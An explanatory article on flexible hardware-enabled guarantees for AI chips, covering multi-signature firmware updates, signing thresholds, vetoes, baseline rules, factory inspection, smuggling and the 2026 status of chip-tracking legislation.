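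Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count the operations used to train a model and encrypt the results. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate system would erase the chips' secret keys. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

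An owner could limit the guarantee processor to proving claims to others, such as that no model trained on its chips had used more than a certain amount of computing, without revealing how the models work. The processor could also enforce rules by halting a training run at an agreed size, requiring a safety test before the run continued, or blocking the transfer of a powerful model's weights to an ordinary chip. It could not detect a user's intentions, because finding a software flaw takes the same computation whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it.

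The guarantees are "flexible" because the rules can change. If one party could change the rules on its own, it would control every chip in the scheme, so the processor would accept new rules only if enough named parties had signed them.

### One update, step by step

Suppose five approvers, each a major state or a group of smaller ones, consider lowering the largest permitted training run from $10^{26}$ operations to $10^{25}$. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, adapt the method that makers of consumer devices use for software updates, but require several signatures instead of one. An update would go roughly like this:

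1. Engineers write new firmware, the software built into the guarantee processor. It contains the lower limit, a version number and an expiry date.
2. Each approver examines the file. An approver that accepts it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with its private key.
3. Data centre operators load the file and the signatures onto their chips. They can use any channel, so the chips need no internet connection.
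4. The guarantee processor computes the hash itself and checks the signatures against the approvers' public keys, which the manufacturer stored in it during assembly. It ignores unknown signers and counts each approver once. If it finds at least $k$ valid signatures, it installs the update.
5. From then on, the processor blocks any run above the new limit and refuses to reinstall an older version.

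A signature is valid only for one exact file, so approvers cannot accept part of a draft. Whoever writes the draft therefore has considerable power over what the rules say, unless the approvers circulate rival versions.

Operators could otherwise decline to install a stricter rule, so each version of the rules would expire, perhaps after three months. A chip that had not received a newer version would then lock or fall back on a stricter basic set of rules. An operator could still use the old limit until its version expired. Shorter lifetimes would reduce this delay but leave the approvers less time to agree on the next version.

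### Choosing the number of signatures

Suppose each of the five approvers signs an acceptable update with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that an update passes, using the same formula as for the council of nine. It also gives the chance that four in a row pass, because the chips need four updates a year if versions last three months.

| Signatures needed | One acceptable update passes | Four in a row pass | Approvers an attacker must capture to force a harmful update | Approvers who can block any update |
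|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 12% | 5 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 71% | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 97% | 3 | 3 |

Requiring four of the five approvers to sign looks like the best compromise for changing the rules. An attacker would have to capture four approvers, and no single approver could block an update. Lowering the threshold to three would make acceptable updates a little more likely to pass but harmful ones much easier to force. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of capturing each approver, it would capture enough to force an update 0.9% of the time at a threshold of three and 0.05% at four.

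Even with a threshold of four, though, the chips would lapse in more than a quarter of years. The approvers could avoid this by requiring fewer signatures to extend the existing rules than to change them. If any three could extend the rules, and each approver signed with probability 0.9, a fresh vote on an extension after a failed update would keep the chips running 99% of the time.

An extension that needed only one signature would be easy to abuse. An approver could sign a stricter version along with everyone else, then secretly extend the old version for its own data centres. If an update needs $k$ signatures out of five and an extension needs $e$, the number of approvers who must sign both is at least

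$$k + e - 5.$$

With thresholds of five and one, one cheating approver is enough. With five and three, three approvers would have to cheat, and with four and three, only two would. Approvers might also keep their keys in devices that won't sign conflicting versions, though this needs more research.

Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different kinds of update, for example a supermajority for new firmware and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range. Updates that change the list of approvers are the most dangerous. If every update needed three of five signatures, any three approvers could remove the other two and keep control permanently. Requiring all five signatures for such changes would prevent this, but then the others could never remove a captured approver without its consent.

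### Why major states would want a veto

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the same two researchers start from a design in which every approver must sign new rules. Without a veto, a major state might fear that the others would slow down a type of chip it mainly uses, or force it to share its technology. Unanimity also makes it harder to use the rules for anything but dangers that all the approvers recognise. The drawback is that the approver least worried about AI decides how strict new rules can be.

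When the chips' rules have an expiry date, the effect of a veto depends on how many signatures an extension needs. If stricter rules need all five signatures but any three approvers can extend the old ones, a state can keep the present limits in force by refusing the stricter version. This favours a state that wants research to continue. If an extension also needs all five, a state that wants research to stop has the advantage, because its refusal to sign eventually stops the chips.

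Petrie and Aarne consider adopting the second arrangement deliberately. Because advanced AI could endanger everyone, they see a case for allowing research only while every major party consents. But a dispute over research should not shut down the AI that hospitals or banks already use, so they suggest applying the veto only to chips used for research and development. Chips that run existing services would continue under the basic rules.

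This separation would be hard to maintain. A model already running as a service can help researchers write code and find more efficient training methods. A state could therefore use its service chips to advance its research during a research shutdown, though it would need other chips to train a large new model.

Giving every approver a veto could also help one that cheats. If an approver found a way to disable the controls on its own chips, it could refuse to sign any update or extension, shutting down everyone else's research while continuing its own. With a threshold of four, the others could renew their rules and repair the flaw without its signature.

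### The rules a dissenting state could fall back on

The basic rules would guarantee two kinds of computing. Petrie and Aarne call these rules a baseline ruleset and compare them to a bill of rights. Clusters too small to do anything very dangerous could run any program, as long as they communicated little with other computers. Larger clusters could run programs that the authorities had approved as safe, such as a specific model with its safeguards in place.

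This fallback makes deadlock less harmful without helping the approvers agree. A state could no longer win concessions by threatening to shut down its neighbours' hospitals. But, as with Romer and Rosenthal's school budgets, people who can tolerate the fallback have less reason to accept a proposal they dislike. Disagreements might therefore last longer, while services keep running and frontier research remains stopped.

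The baseline also gives a state that has lost a vote a way out. Instead of accepting the new version of the rules, the state could let its current ones expire and fall back on the baseline. This exit would be limited because the state would lose the ability to train frontier models, so the baseline alone is unlikely to persuade major states to give up a veto.

If the baseline were too loose, a state could use the fallback to escape the jointly approved rules. It could stay on the fallback forever, so nobody could reliably make it install a fix for a flaw discovered later. Better training methods would also make the permitted clusters more capable over time. And a developer could train several small models separately, then combine them into a larger system, although Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than training one large model.

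A state could leave more completely by making ordinary chips. No country has a full domestic supply chain for the most advanced ones, so this would take time, and others could react in the meantime. The baseline would make the wait easier by keeping the state's existing services running.

Whether leaving would pay depends on the alternative. Petrie and Aarne offer a simple model of two rival powers in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth $W$, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If $d$ is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and $p$ is the chance that the first to defect would otherwise win, neither gains by defecting as long as

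$$W(1-d)p < 1.$$

With $W = 1.5$ and $d = 0.1$, the agreement holds if the first defector has less than a 74% chance of winning. If victory is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 56%, so the result depends heavily on a value that nobody can measure. In this model, automatic enforcement also has a weakness. A state that secretly disabled its chips' controls might have a high chance of winning, because its rival's chips would still obey the rules. If chips only reported violations, the rival could respond as soon as it detected one.

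### What exists in late 2026

Petrie and Aarne wanted these chips to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that deployment could take two to four years if engineers could add the system to existing hardware or install it as firmware. Building it into new chips would take about 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer began work until the new chips replaced the old ones in frontier development.

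No finished flexHEG chip appears to have reached the market by December 2026. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) found that full on-chip governance was not yet available for most hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from the same month, concluded that methods for confirming what AI chips are computing still needed research before regulators could rely on them.

Work on the parts has begun. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* describes a 2024 funding round that aimed to speed up prototypes. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures that protect AI hardware from physical tampering, according to a job advertisement posted by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong.

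Location tracking is much closer to widespread use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, and the company will require some overseas cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The proposed Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced chips and tell the US government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users, as The Standard explains in *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

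The Chip Security Act would help the United States find diverted chips but not switch them off. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster's plan resembles the enforcement half of flexHEG, but the US government would presumably issue the licences alone. Engineers could later program such chips to require several countries' signatures, but it would be harder to persuade a government that already had sole control to share it.

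### Who makes and inspects the chips

A state joining the scheme would have to trust chips that a rival might have designed or made. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location checks could give the United States hidden access to secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

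Publishing the design would let outsiders look for flaws, but it would not prove that a factory had followed the design. Petrie and Aarne want inspectors from each major bloc in the factories, and independent tests of every guarantee processor. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, in much more detail. If a saboteur added $m$ altered devices to the supply, the sample would include at least one of them with probability

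$$1 - 0.999^{m}.$$

The chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 63% if 1,000 devices have been altered, but less than 10% if 100 have. Sampling would therefore work better against a secret training run, which needs many chips, than against the theft of a model's weights, which might take only one.

Two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly weaken the rules. But either could stop the chips by building in a fault that made its processor disagree, which would give it a veto that no treaty had granted.

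### Chips outside the scheme

The rules would bind only chips with a guarantee processor, and the chips already in data centres do not have one. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. During that time, governments would have to register the old chips, inspect the data centres that hold them, and add the new controls where possible. Powerful gaming chips could probably be exempt, because a developer would struggle to collect enough of them unnoticed.

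Smuggling could leave many chips off such a register. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer that some smuggled shipments contain as many as 10,000 chips.

Smuggled flexHEG chips would be less useful than ordinary ones, because they would still obey the rules and need signed updates. FlexHEG chips could also block the transfer of powerful models to chips outside the scheme. Someone with a hidden stock of ordinary chips would then have to train a model from scratch or steal one. A government might have the money and secrecy to do either, so inspectors and intelligence agencies would still have to look for hidden data centres.

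### Whether separate keys have separate owners

Requiring several signatures gives little protection if one party controls most of the keys, because a chip can check that the signatures match different keys but not who controls those keys. In the 2022 theft from Ronin, a cryptocurrency network, one firm held most of the keys needed to approve a withdrawal. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, treats the key that signs licences as the source of authority over a similar hardware scheme.

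One company could end up controlling several approvers' keys without anyone planning it, if the approvers hired the same contractor to run their signing equipment or bought it from a supplier that could copy their keys. A dishonest manufacturer could also replace the approvers' public keys with its own during assembly. Inspectors could detect that by reading the public keys stored in a random sample of chips, but learning how many copies of a private key existed would be much harder. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving an approver had not signed an update would probably require evidence from every device that held its private key.

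Each approver could create its key inside a tamper-resistant device that never released it, while the other approvers' inspectors watched. This would make secret copies much harder to obtain, though a powerful government could still pressure an ally to sign.
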